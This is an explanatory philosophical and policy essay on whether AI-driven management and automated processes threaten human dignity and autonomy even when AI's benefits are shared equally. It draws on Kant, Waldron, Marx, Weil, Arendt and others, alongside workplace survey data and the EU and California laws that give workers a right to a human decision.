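# Loss of human dignity and autonomy from AI, as distinct from unequal distribution of its benefits

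## What do dignity, autonomy and distributional harm mean?

Much of the argument about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns distribution, such as who loses a job, who collects the profits, and which applicants a biased system turns away. A different objection is that AI, together with the companies and public agencies that run it, could subject people to processes that nobody answers for, and that this would be wrong even if everyone received an equal share of what AI produces. Social critics made similar objections to factories and bureaucracies long before computers. Writers usually express this objection in terms of dignity and autonomy, but they use both words in several senses, and the meaning of the objection depends largely on which sense they intend.

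### The equal-shares case

Imagine two societies with the same technology. In both, AI does most of the productive work, and everyone gets an equal share of the resulting income and services. In the first, people decide how they work and who governs them, and they can change their minds. In the second, the managed society, automated systems assign work, set hours, grant or refuse permits and settle disputes, and people cannot question a decision or change the systems. What, if anything, is wrong with the managed society?

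A distributional harm is a wrong in how much of some good, such as income, jobs or services, each person gets. If a firm replaces half its staff with software and the owners keep the savings, the staff have a distributional complaint, and a large enough transfer of money would resolve most of it. In the equal-shares case, that transfer has already been made, so any remaining complaint cannot be about money. It could still be about an unequal share of something else, such as power or social standing, which is roughly what a follower of John Rawls or a relational egalitarian would suspect. The case cannot settle that question by itself because it equalises only income and services.

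Perhaps nothing is wrong with the managed society if the systems are good enough to give everyone the work and the home they would have picked anyway. *Autonomy and Options*, Wall's paper on how a range of choices contributes to well-being, describes a similar case. A person has almost no significant options, yet leads the life they want, and gets it because they would have chosen it. But they have no control over getting it. Wall also describes someone who deliberates over several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one open. The outcome is the same as with a real choice, but the person still judges that the choice lacked something important. Readers who do not share that reaction will find little to object to in the managed society at its best.

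### Two senses of dignity

Kant gave the best-known account of dignity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. Kant ascribed dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He also held that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because a passenger, for example, uses a bus driver as a means without wronging anyone. Kant's own example of a wrong is a lying promise, because the person who believes it could not possibly agree to how the liar is using them.

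Kant held that skill and diligence in labour have a price, which means that something equivalent can replace them. A machine that does a translator's work more cheaply is such an equivalent. If automation violates dignity in Kant's sense, the violation must therefore lie in how an employer or a state treats the translator, not merely in the machine taking over the work.

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, starts from law instead of moral philosophy. Dignity used to belong to kings, bishops and judges, and it varied with their rank. Waldron hypothesizes that modern law kept the high rank and gave it to everybody. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's image of a caste society with only one caste, a high one. An assault on an ordinary person then becomes something like an assault on a prince. On this account dignity is a status that calls for respecting the person who holds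 it, rather than a valuable thing to protect or produce more of.

In law, that respect takes concrete forms. Courts hold hearings where the people concerned put their side and challenge the evidence against them, and the tribunal must answer their arguments in its reasons. Waldron contrasts this with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has their own view of how a rule applies to them, and a hearing takes account of it. Waldron also relies on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws was an affront to their dignity because it showed indifference to their ability to understand rules and guide their actions by them.

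The managed society looks bad by this standard. Nobody in it ranks above anybody else, but Waldron's idea is of a *high* and equal rank, and a society can give everyone an equal rank without giving them a high one. If no one can get a hearing, everyone has the same standing as the dilapidated house. The result under Kant's formula is less clear, because systems that run everything for the inhabitants' own good are not plainly using them merely as a means.

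Waldron may overstate his distance from Kant. He grants that Kant's later political writings treat dignity as a rank. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that Kant's claims about humanity in the *Groundwork* are also best understood as claims about a status. The reviewer of *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews did not accept most of Waldron's criticism of moral theories of dignity. The two accounts are compatible enough to combine into one definition. Dignity is the standing of a person whom others may not treat merely as a means or an object, and to whom they owe reasons. An argument can still rest on only one half of this definition.

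### The conditions of autonomy

Kant called autonomy the ground of dignity, but he used the word more narrowly than most people do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives. Complaints about AI mostly concern personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgement, with real options and without manipulation.

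The philosopher Joseph Raz set out three conditions for autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom*. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means, roughly, that other people are not coercing or manipulating the person. Raz gives the example of a man in a pit who lacks autonomy. In Wall's retelling, the man is there through bad luck, not because anyone pushed or tricked him. His mind works and no one is coercing or manipulating him, but he has only trivial choices, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms.

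Philosophers disagree about how good the options must be. Raz thought autonomy was valuable only in the pursuit of what is good. The later paper *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that claim too strong, and Wall argues that for some people a range of options is adequate only if it includes bad ones. This disagreement matters for the managed society, where the systems might remove only options that are bad for people. Wall also points out that having more options is not always better, because some are so enticing that adding them leads people away from the plans they care about.

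Wall also distinguishes living autonomously from autonomously choosing a way of life. His example is John Stuart Mill's discussion of women who freely entered polygamous Mormon marriages, which Mill regarded as a form of bondage. Mill thought the women chose that life but no longer directed their own lives once in it. The people of the managed society might likewise have voted for the systems in a fair referendum, with no provision for voting them out. That choice would be autonomous, but it would not answer the complaint, because they would not be living autonomously in the sense Wall adopts, which requires people to go on making their own decisions.

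Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, apply ideas of this kind to AI and treat autonomy as a separate aim from fairness. Their model is broader than Raz's. It includes the capacity for self-determination, the duties this capacity imposes on others, the respect a person actually receives, the person's self-respect, and the exercise of the capacity. People who have every opportunity to run their own lives but defer blindly to an authority fail to exercise it. The model treats money, law and information as external resources. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare these to oxygen, because nobody can be autonomous without oxygen, but having it is not part of being autonomous. Distribution therefore affects autonomy, since people cannot choose food or books they cannot afford. Equal shares would supply the money but would not guarantee the other conditions.

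Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that present AI systems cannot disrespect anyone, at least not literally, because they are not moral agents. They propose that norms about what a thing *ought to be like* still apply to machines. A clock ought to show the time. It has no duty to do so, but the clockmaker has a duty to make clocks that work. Similarly, an AI system ought to be the kind of thing that does not coerce or manipulate people, overrule their decisions about their own good, encourage blind deference, or convey to them that they cannot run their own lives. The corresponding duties fall on designers, sellers, users and legislators.

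Laitinen and Sahlgren play down several common worries. They think a recommendation that is clearly presented as one leaves the choice with the user, and that handing a task to an assistant can itself be an autonomous act. They also reject the argument that a decision based on group statistics must fail to treat someone as an individual. They think this depends on whether the information captures the morally relevant facts about that person in enough detail. This may well be right about autonomy, but it leaves open whether the person can claim a hearing, which is a matter of dignity in Waldron's sense.

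A person can lose either dignity or autonomy and keep the other. Suppose a hospital's software estimates what an elderly patient's remaining years are worth and prints the figure on her wristband, where the whole ward can see it. The staff then give her every treatment she asks for, and she makes all her own decisions, with good options and no pressure. The hospital has still put a price on her and lowered her standing in front of other people. The man in the pit, by contrast, has lost his autonomy, though nobody has treated him as an object or denied him a reason.

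His case also shows that a person can lose autonomy without being wronged. Someone who complains that AI has narrowed people's lives still has to say who owed them better, such as the designers and legislators Laitinen and Sahlgren point to. The loss itself may be just as serious when nobody is to blame. Wall argues that whether other people or natural obstacles close off someone's options matters less than philosophers commonly suppose.

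### Is "dignity" too vague to use?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial that dignity is a useless concept, and that autonomy can serve any purpose people use dignity for. Her test is to delete the word and see whether the argument loses anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a 2008 article that Waldron quotes, called dignity a "squishy, subjective notion" and accused people who use it of contradicting themselves, because they condemn slavery for taking away dignity but also claim that nothing can take dignity away. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as the main test in its anti-discrimination law because the notion was confusing and hard to apply.

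Stahl and colleagues (2023), in *Dignity*, a chapter of a book on AI ethics, apply Macklin's test to a real case. In 2017 Ibrahim Diallo's access card stopped working at his office in Los Angeles. Automated messages followed with orders to disable his accounts, and security staff escorted him out of the building. His line manager could not find out why at first, but three weeks later traced the dismissal to an employee who had left the company without approving an action in the system, and Diallo got his job back. Stahl and colleagues allow that being marched out like a thief can take away a person's dignity, but they think the word adds nothing, because everyone can see that the dismissal was wrong and the remedy is a more transparent system in which people can intervene.

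They are right that nobody needs the concept of dignity to conclude that the man was wronged. The concept is more useful for identifying exactly what the wrong was. Three weeks' back pay would make up for the lost income, but not for guards removing him on orders for which no one could give him a reason. The remedies that Stahl and colleagues recommend are meant to address that second wrong.

Waldron's direct reply to Macklin and Pinker is weak. He says that they dislike the Catholic positions on abortion and stem-cell research that people defend in the name of dignity, and that they take little interest in what the word means. Even if he is right, this does not answer the deletion test. His reply to the charge of contradiction is better. A free man can be in chains, because "free" refers to both his legal status and the treatment that status entitles him to. "Dignity" works the same way,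 so a slaveholder violates the slave's standing but cannot cancel it.

The hospital wristband example is a fair reply to Macklin, because the patient is wronged even though their autonomy is intact. Pinker could say that the hospital fails to respect the person, and he agrees that such respect is what ultimately matters. He and Waldron would then disagree about little more than a word. Defenders of dignity can sensibly concede to both critics that an argument from dignity has to state which sense of the word it uses. The claim may be that someone uses people merely as a means, puts a price on something that has none, or denies people a hearing and reasons. Unless the sense is specified, "AI threatens human dignity" is too vague to assess. Becker (2022) partly specifies it in *Dignity in Digital Ethics*, reading dignity as a claim to careful treatment that fits a person's particular situation,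 and as the idea that people do not abase themselves or others.

### What makes a process impersonal

An impersonal process is a rule, market, bureaucracy or technical system that directs people without any particular person deciding each case. Ibrahim Diallo lost his job through such a process. Someone wrote the software, the departed employee left a step undone, and the guards obeyed the messages, but none of them decided to dismiss him.

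Most impersonal processes are harmless. Laitinen and Sahlgren repeat Charles Taylor's remark that having to stop at a red light doesn't really violate anyone's autonomy. Law itself is largely impersonal, and Waldron thinks it respects dignity partly because it usually relies on people to learn the rule, work out what it requires of them and adjust their own conduct, without an official intervening. A law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed in fog leaves them to judge what is reasonable. A law requiring them to slow by 15 miles an hour when visibility drops below a hundred metres leaves them less to judge, though they still have to understand it and act on it. A device in the engine that slows the car automatically might save the most lives, but it leaves drivers nothing to do.

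So the absence of a human decider cannot be the whole of what is wrong with the managed society. Its people also have no means of understanding the systems, contesting a decision or changing the rules, and each of these is a separate lack. Republican political theorists would add domination, which is subjection to a power that one does not control, if there can be domination where no one dominates. The original objection to AI thus breaks up into several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

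- Can an employer pay workers well and still treat them merely as a means, for instance by letting software pace and rate everything they do?
- Can people who build and use a technology end up under its direction, although nobody intended that?
- Does a process that no one controls wrong the people it directs, or is it more like the pit, a misfortune with no one to blame?
- If the power over people were wise and entirely benevolent, would they still have a complaint?
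- When a machine decides correctly about someone, and no one will explain the decision or hear an appeal, has anyone wronged that person?
- Do people who rely on AI assistants get worse at forming their own judgements? This one is a matter for experiments more than for philosophy.
- With incomes secure, what would people lose if nobody needed their work?
- Is the complaint that remains in the equal-shares case really about inequality after all, with power or standing in the place of money?
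- Could people keep the ability to correct and stop AI systems, and still have good reason to make the complaint?

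## Can well-paid work still degrade the worker?

Karl Marx argued in 1844 that a good wage could not resolve every complaint about a bad job, though it does resolve many. This makes him an early source for the claim that something would still be wrong even if everyone received an equal share. His notes came out only in 1932, as the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*.

### Marx on wages and dignity

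In the part of the notes called "Estranged Labour", Marx describes four ways in which wage labour separates workers from something that should be theirs, which he calls alienation. First, workers do not own what they make. A weaver's cloth becomes the mill owner's capital, and the more the weaver produces, the more power the owner has over weavers. Second, the work itself belongs to someone else, and workers feel at home only when they are not working. As a rough test of this, Marx observes that people shun such labour "like the plague" once nothing compels them to do it.

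Marx's claim that workers are alienated from their human capacities depends on a theory of human nature. He argues that bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need, while people also produce when they need nothing and care whether the result is beautiful. He calls this free, conscious activity the "species-character" of human beings, and he thinks wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive. He concludes that workers also become alienated from one another, because each comes to see the others through the relationship they have at work.

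As Marx says, higher pay would leave most of this unchanged. A forced rise in wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave", and would not win for workers or their labour "their human status and dignity". (The German word for dignity here is *Würde*, which Kant also uses.) Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the French socialist, wanted equal wages for everyone. Marx argues that this would only put all people in the relation to their labour that the worker has now, and society would become "an abstract capitalist". He does not repeat the word "dignity" when he discusses equal wages, but he introduces Proudhon's proposal with "Indeed, even", so he plainly means it as a harder case of the same point.

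An abstract capitalist who pays everyone the same closely resembles the managed society, in which incomes are equal and automated systems assign the work. But Proudhon's workers get their equal wage for working, whereas people could receive an equal share of what AI produces whether or not they work. Someone with that income can leave a degrading job. Marx calls wage labour "forced labor" because people need the wage to live, so a secure income would remove much of what he objects to. His argument is therefore stronger against equal wages than against equal unconditional incomes, unless the systems also stop people from leaving.

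The appeal to human nature is also open to doubt. A tax clerk might find her job dull, earn a great deal, and spend the money on sailing. On Marx's account, she has made her life's activity a mere means to her existence. She could reply that she exercises her human capacities on the boat, and it is hard to see why she would be wrong. Her boredom with tax returns does not mean that anyone treats her merely as a means. If her job threatens her dignity, someone at work must be doing something to her or withholding something from her.

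### The worker as an appendage

Marx was more specific in chapter 15 of *Capital*, Volume One (1867), which deals with machinery. He quotes two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired it. In the first, many workers cooperate to tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is "a vast automaton", and the workers are its conscious organs, subordinate to the power that moves it. Marx says the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second is characteristic of its use by capital. He did not think that machines by themselves degrade people, and he remarks that workers took time to learn to attack the way employers used machines instead of the machines.

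Marx argues in chapter 25 of *Capital* that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". In a handicraft the worker uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him", and he becomes its "mere living appendage". His skill passes to the machine, so the owner can replace workers at any time without stopping production. The knowledge behind production also ends up with the owner. Even lighter work becomes "a sort of torture", because the worker still has to do it after the machine has made it uninteresting.

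Replaceability is a weak ground for a complaint about dignity, since Kant held that skill and diligence have a price. Marx's remarks on factory discipline offer a better one. The owner draws up the factory's rules like a private legislator, without the division of powers or the representation that the middle classes demanded from governments. The overlooker's book of penalties replaces the slave-driver's lash, and fines can make broken rules more profitable for the owner than kept ones. Workers have no part in making the rules and no one to hear their side, and a higher wage doesn't change that. Marx's complaint is close to Waldron's idea of dignity, which has its origins in aristocratic rank.

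### Weil and Braverman on who does the thinking

The French philosopher Simone Weil took leave from teaching and worked in three factories in and around Paris between December 1934 and August 1935, mostly on piece rates. Her journal and letters about the experience appeared after her death in *La Condition ouvrière* (1951). She wrote that speed and orders made the work a kind of slavery. She had to repeat each movement faster than she could think, which ruled out even daydreaming, and orders could come at any moment, which she had no choice but to obey. Within weeks she had become docile and lost the sense that she had any rights, though she had expected oppression to make her rebel.

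Weil was only one worker, an unusually frail intellectual in unskilled jobs, and her coworkers may have felt differently. Her testimony is still useful because it describes something that job satisfaction surveys could miss. If degrading work makes people docile, some of them will stop complaining about it.

She also disagreed with Marx about the cause. In a 1934 essay on liberty and oppression, she argued that workers are subordinate because of how a factory is organised, not because of who owns it, so expropriating the owners would not end their subordination. She later wrote that the labour movement, in its demands over wages, had acted like a bystander who sees the devil bargaining for a poor man's soul and protests that the offer is too low.

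Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the most influential account of how that organisation came about in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His main source was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to collect the knowledge that craftsmen carried in their heads, move all the planning into an office, and give each worker exact instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor's favourite example was a labourer he called Schmidt, who followed orders about when to lift and when to rest. Schmidt went from loading about 12 tons of pig iron a day to 47, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished the story, but it illustrates his offer of higher pay, in this case 60% more, to workers who gave up all judgement about how to do their jobs.

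Braverman's critics replied that managers often do better by leaving skilled workers some discretion, and that the number of jobs requiring education kept growing. EU Neighbours South's *Work in the digital era* summarises a more recent European finding that gives some support to both sides. Employment is shifting away from routine occupations, as the critics would expect, but the work in many professional jobs is becoming more routine and more subject to digital control.

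### Can a wage make up for it?

Unpleasant jobs often have to pay more to attract workers, as Adam Smith noticed. Economists can therefore object that a person with decent alternatives who takes a closely supervised job for the extra money has judged the bargain worthwhile, and that respecting their autonomy seems to include respecting that judgement.

People seem willing to give up some pay for control over their work. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for call-centre jobs in the United States different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would have given up 20% of the wage to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice. Losing control over their hours therefore matters a lot to applicants, but because the amount is finite, it also suggests that higher pay can make up for this particular loss.

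However, someone's willingness to accept a condition for more pay does not show that the condition is acceptable. A man who lets his manager insult him for an extra £200 a week is still being insulted. Wall's distinction between choosing a life autonomously and living it autonomously also applies, because someone can freely choose a job in which they direct none of their own work.

Still, people who can resign next week are in a much better position than the inhabitants of the managed society. The claim that well-paid work degrades people is probably weak when the worker can realistically leave for a job with more discretion. It is much stronger if every available job works the same way, because leaving would not help. The prevalence of the practice therefore matters to the philosophical argument as well as to policy.

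### Management by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, rate or discipline workers. In a warehouse, for example, software might divide customers' orders into single items and send them one at a time, with their locations, to a worker's handheld scanner. The scanner records the time of each scan, so the employer knows how fast everyone is working without sending anyone to watch. The software then scores each worker's speed against a target or other workers' speeds. The score might affect bonuses and shifts. A low score can trigger a warning, and some delivery platforms may close the worker's account.

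When employers manage workers through software, they use the same record to supervise and to penalise them. A steam engine drove everyone in the mill at one speed, but software can set a separate pace for each worker, including people who work far from any machine, such as home carers. Political theorists such as James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad describe this kind of control in gig work as domination, which does not depend on how well the work pays.

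The broadest data on employers come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software, which the OECD groups into instructing workers (for instance, allocating shifts or tasks), monitoring them (from their working speed to the tone of their calls) and evaluating them (setting targets, rewarding and sanctioning). A firm counts as an adopter if it has a tool for any one of the 15 uses, whether or not the tool involves AI.

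By that definition, 90% of American firms, 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% of Japanese firms are adopters. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms used at least ten of the 15 tools. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that European firms usually use three to five. Tools for evaluation are much less common in Europe (35%) than tools for instruction (69%), and across all six countries only 14% of firms use software to sanction poor performance.

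Other surveys give very different totals, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2025) attributes to differences in definitions, respondents and question wording.

| Survey | Unit | Share with algorithmic management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD employer survey, United States | Firms | 90% |
| OECD employer survey, four European countries | Firms | 79% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers in the EU | 51.3% |
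| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Workers in the EU | 42.3% |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | Firms in the EU | 14.5% |

Both employers' lobbies and people who argue that workers cannot escape algorithmic management can quote this table selectively, because its estimates vary so widely. The high figures include firms that only use software to schedule shifts. In the European Working Conditions Survey, the share of workers affected ranges from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark, and few people think of Danish workers as degraded. Prevalence alone is therefore weak evidence about dignity. According to EPRS, most of the tools assist human managers rather than replace them, although they often make work more intense.

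Sixty per cent of the managers in the OECD survey thought that the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said that they could not follow the software's logic. So over a quarter of the people nominally in charge describe something close to an impersonal process. Braverman might also have noted that the reported gain in autonomy was the managers' own, and that the survey did not ask the workers.

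### What happens to workers' autonomy

Surveys of workers mostly find that close digital control goes with less autonomy, though the pattern is uneven.

The best long-run evidence concerns industrial robots, not AI. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined European worker surveys with data on robot use in 14 industries and 20 countries from 2005 to 2021. As an industry adopted more robots, its workers found their work less meaningful, had less autonomy and got on less well with colleagues, but felt no less competent. The effects were modest, with a doubling of robots reducing meaning and autonomy by about 1% each. Workers doing repetitive tasks fared worse. People who worked with computers, and so had some control over the machines, could keep their autonomy even in industries adopting robots. This fits Marx's view that workers may either control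 a machine or merely tend it, even when the machine is the same.

The strongest source on current software is AIM-WORK, a survey by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. It ran in 2024 and 2025, and the JRC describes it as representative of the working-age population in all 27 EU countries. About a third of workers used AI for their work. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that software automatically allocated working time for 24% of workers and that employers monitored the calls or emails of 12%. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* adds that 37% had their hours tracked.

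According to Digital Watch, workers under the full range of digital control, or whose physical work was under such control, often reported more stress and less autonomy. The effects seemed milder for people whose employers mainly tracked information work, particularly if they worked remotely. This is a correlation at one point in time, and causation could partly run the other way, since jobs that never had much autonomy are easier to hand over to software. *Computer in command* (FEPS, 2024) found the same association in a survey of more than 6,000 Nordic trade-union members, who are not a representative sample but are generally decently paid.

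Online platform work is an extreme case. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, from the EU agency for living and working conditions, classes 43% of the online platform workers in its survey as under "comprehensive control". These workers are heavily monitored, receive scores and game-like rewards, do tasks assigned by the software or the client, and face penalties for poor performance. But many people in the wider platform economy are also very badly paid. In a French survey cited in Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. Such cases can't show how much of the complaint would remain at €40 an hour. The Nordic union members and the professionals whose work is becoming more routine are better evidence that well-paid work can still degrade the worker, though they have lost less.

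*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents were free to ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, with the largest gains among novices, and customers asked less often to speak to a manager. Novices could deal with more on their own, which sounds like an increase in discretion. However, the assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so their knowledge went into a program much as Taylor wanted the craftsman's knowledge to go to the planning office. The program then passed it on to other workers as advice rather than as the orders Taylor would have issued.

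Who designs the system seems to matter as much as what it can do. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) ran an experiment in three German firms, where workers, managers and works-council representatives discussed the design of a new technology. They agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* overstates this as a finding that consultation did both. The participants were judging a design, not its results, and three firms is a very small sample. Still, the experiment bears on Marx's complaint about the factory code, because these workers had a say in designing the technology.

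### What the law now requires

Two new laws give some workers a right to a human decision. One is the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states have until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. It covers people who get their work through digital platforms, including drivers, couriers, cleaners, carers and translators. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes they are an employee, and Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform has to prove otherwise.

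The directive also regulates the software. According to Punto Informatico's *Gig economy*, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. According to Human Rights Watch, they also may not track off-duty workers or predict who will join a union, and they must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. These protections are fairly close to the procedural rights that Waldron associates with dignity.

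Most workers could not yet rely on them when the deadline passed. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), although Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employee status. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted eight states, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. In an EUobserver report carried by Europinione, Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute said the delay was not especially surprising. She was more worried that some governments, such as the Czech one, might use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

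California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers ordinary employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate. The employer must tell the employee in writing that the system was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it, and must give the name or number of someone to contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's own data that the system used.

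The act is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). It does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects that the courts will have to interpret the word. The act helps employees a little because, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is too small to deter a large company.

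The California act gives workers less of a hearing than the directive does. The reviewer may interview witnesses but does not have to hear from the person about to lose the job, and the notice need not give reasons for the decision. The act probably would not have helped Ibrahim Diallo either, even though he worked in Los Angeles. It applies to systems that derive a score, classification or recommendation from machine learning, statistics or data analysis, and it expressly excludes tools for managing identity and access. Diallo was dismissed because a departed employee had failed to approve a step, and no score was involved.

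A right to a human decision does not by itself limit how hard the work may be. Suppose a warehouse in California sets a rate that leaves no time to think, and a worker misses it for a month. The employer complies with the act if a conscientious manager checks the scans, confirms that the worker was too slow, and dismisses them with a plain-language notice. None of this changes the speed of the work, which Weil complained about. Social Europe makes a similar point about data protection law, which a system can satisfy while imposing unreasonable targets. The European Commission was hoping to adopt a Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026 with a chapter on algorithmic management, which could extend some of the platform workers' protections to other workers.

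## Can technology come to direct the people who use it?

The manager who dismisses that warehouse worker may have no more say over the pace of work than the worker. Software calculates the target, and the firm may have bought the software mainly because its rivals had it. Marx blamed owners for the way machines drive people, but several twentieth-century writers thought that owners and managers were also caught up in a process that nobody directed. They disagreed about how this happens. The slogan that technology controls its users covers at least five separate claims, some much stronger than others.

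None of these writers thought that machines have wills of their own. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a survey of their work by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, compares technology to a car that still has someone at the wheel, but whose relationship to its driver is no longer the one people expect from an ordinary tool.

### Offices that nobody can do without

Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote more about offices than about machines. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he explains why bureaucracy spread. States and large firms need quick, consistent and predictable decisions. An office with written rules, files and trained, salaried officials can supply them, because each official applies the rules regardless of who the person is. Administration by local notables or a ruler's favourites cannot keep up, any more than handwork can keep up with machines,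 so rivals adopt the same kind of office. After that, nobody can do without it, because each official handles one small step and needs the salary, the public relies on the services, and the head of government knows less about most matters than the staff do.

Weber's example is Bismarck, who had run Germany for two decades when the Kaiser dismissed him in 1890. Bismarck was surprised to see officials he had appointed carry on as if nothing much had happened. The example shows that a bureaucracy will work for whoever is in charge, which hardly suggests a machine directing its users. But it also supports the opposite view, because whoever is in charge has to govern through the bureaucracy.

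Ignoring who people are ends a good deal of favouritism, but it harms anyone whose case the rule-makers did not foresee. Weber did not think a change of ownership would help. In a 1918 lecture on socialism, he told Austrian officers that taking firms away from their owners would produce more officials, and that the dictatorship of the official, not of the worker, was advancing.

Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, was more interested in who answers for a decision. She defined bureaucracy as rule by an intricate system of offices in which no one bears responsibility, and she called it rule by Nobody. A decision passes through several offices, and each official answers for one step, but none of them can answer for the result. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by Nobody must be the most tyrannical kind, because there is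 no one left to ask. Similarly, Ibrahim Diallo's line manager could not at first find out why the system had dismissed Diallo.

Arendt had earlier used "bureaucracy" for something cruder. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), she first wrote about it as colonial rule in India, Egypt and Algeria, where European officials governed outside the law. Later she worried that educated administrators would replace self-government in democracies. By the closing passage of the 1969 essay, which The New York Review of Books reprinted in 2013, her account no longer required a ruling group and was very close to the managed society: "where all are equally powerless we have a tyranny without a tyrant".

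But "Rule by Nobody" can be used as an excuse. Elbe, in *Herrschaft des Niemand*, connects the phrase with how Arendt had described the perpetrators of administrative mass murder since 1945, long before she reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial. Arendt did not accept the excuse. In her book on the trial, she compared an official who pleads that anyone in his post would have done the same to a criminal who points to the crime statistics. Rule by Nobody is therefore better understood as a fault in how an organisation assigns responsibility, and the people who built it that way bear some responsibility for the fault.

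Arendt also observed that every government up to her time had relied on people's cooperation, and that even a dictator needs police and informers who go along with him. She allowed for one future exception, robot soldiers, which would remove that need. Clerks are a weaker check than soldiers, but they can refuse an order, leak a file or bend a rule for someone in trouble, and software that replaced them might do none of this. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, have since developed this idea much further.

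### Efficiency and the aims it displaces

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, used the word "technique" in *La Technique* (1954) for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including accounting, advertising and opinion polling. As Winner reconstructs the argument, people assume they already know what they mean by happiness or justice, so they stop discussing it and compare only the means, by efficiency. Once everyone accepts that standard, the choice between two methods has only one possible answer, and the person choosing is just "a device for recording effects and results".

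Ellul gives the example of electricity. Separate local networks cost more to run and make the lines harder to plan, so technical staff everywhere want to join them up. Through a series of sensible engineering decisions, towns stop running their own supply without anyone having to decide that they should.

Winner also criticized opinion polls because they keep the views that pollsters can count and drop the rest. An interviewer once asked him whether he agreed that the gas company's employees were prompt and courteous. He had no real opinion on that, but he did have strong views about private ownership of utilities, which the form had no place for. His answers presumably went into the total as public feedback.

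Winner himself added the mechanism of "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It starts in large technical systems, which need coordination and whose managers have to plan years ahead. Customers, voters and legislators who make up their own minds put those plans at risk, so the managers try to control them too. Winner's examples include dominating the market, influencing regulators, advertising, and announcing a shortage that only expansion can fix. An organisation that has achieved its purpose may also look for a new one. After the moon landings, NASA proposed space shuttles, asteroid colonies and trips to Mars, and Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the team must not break up.

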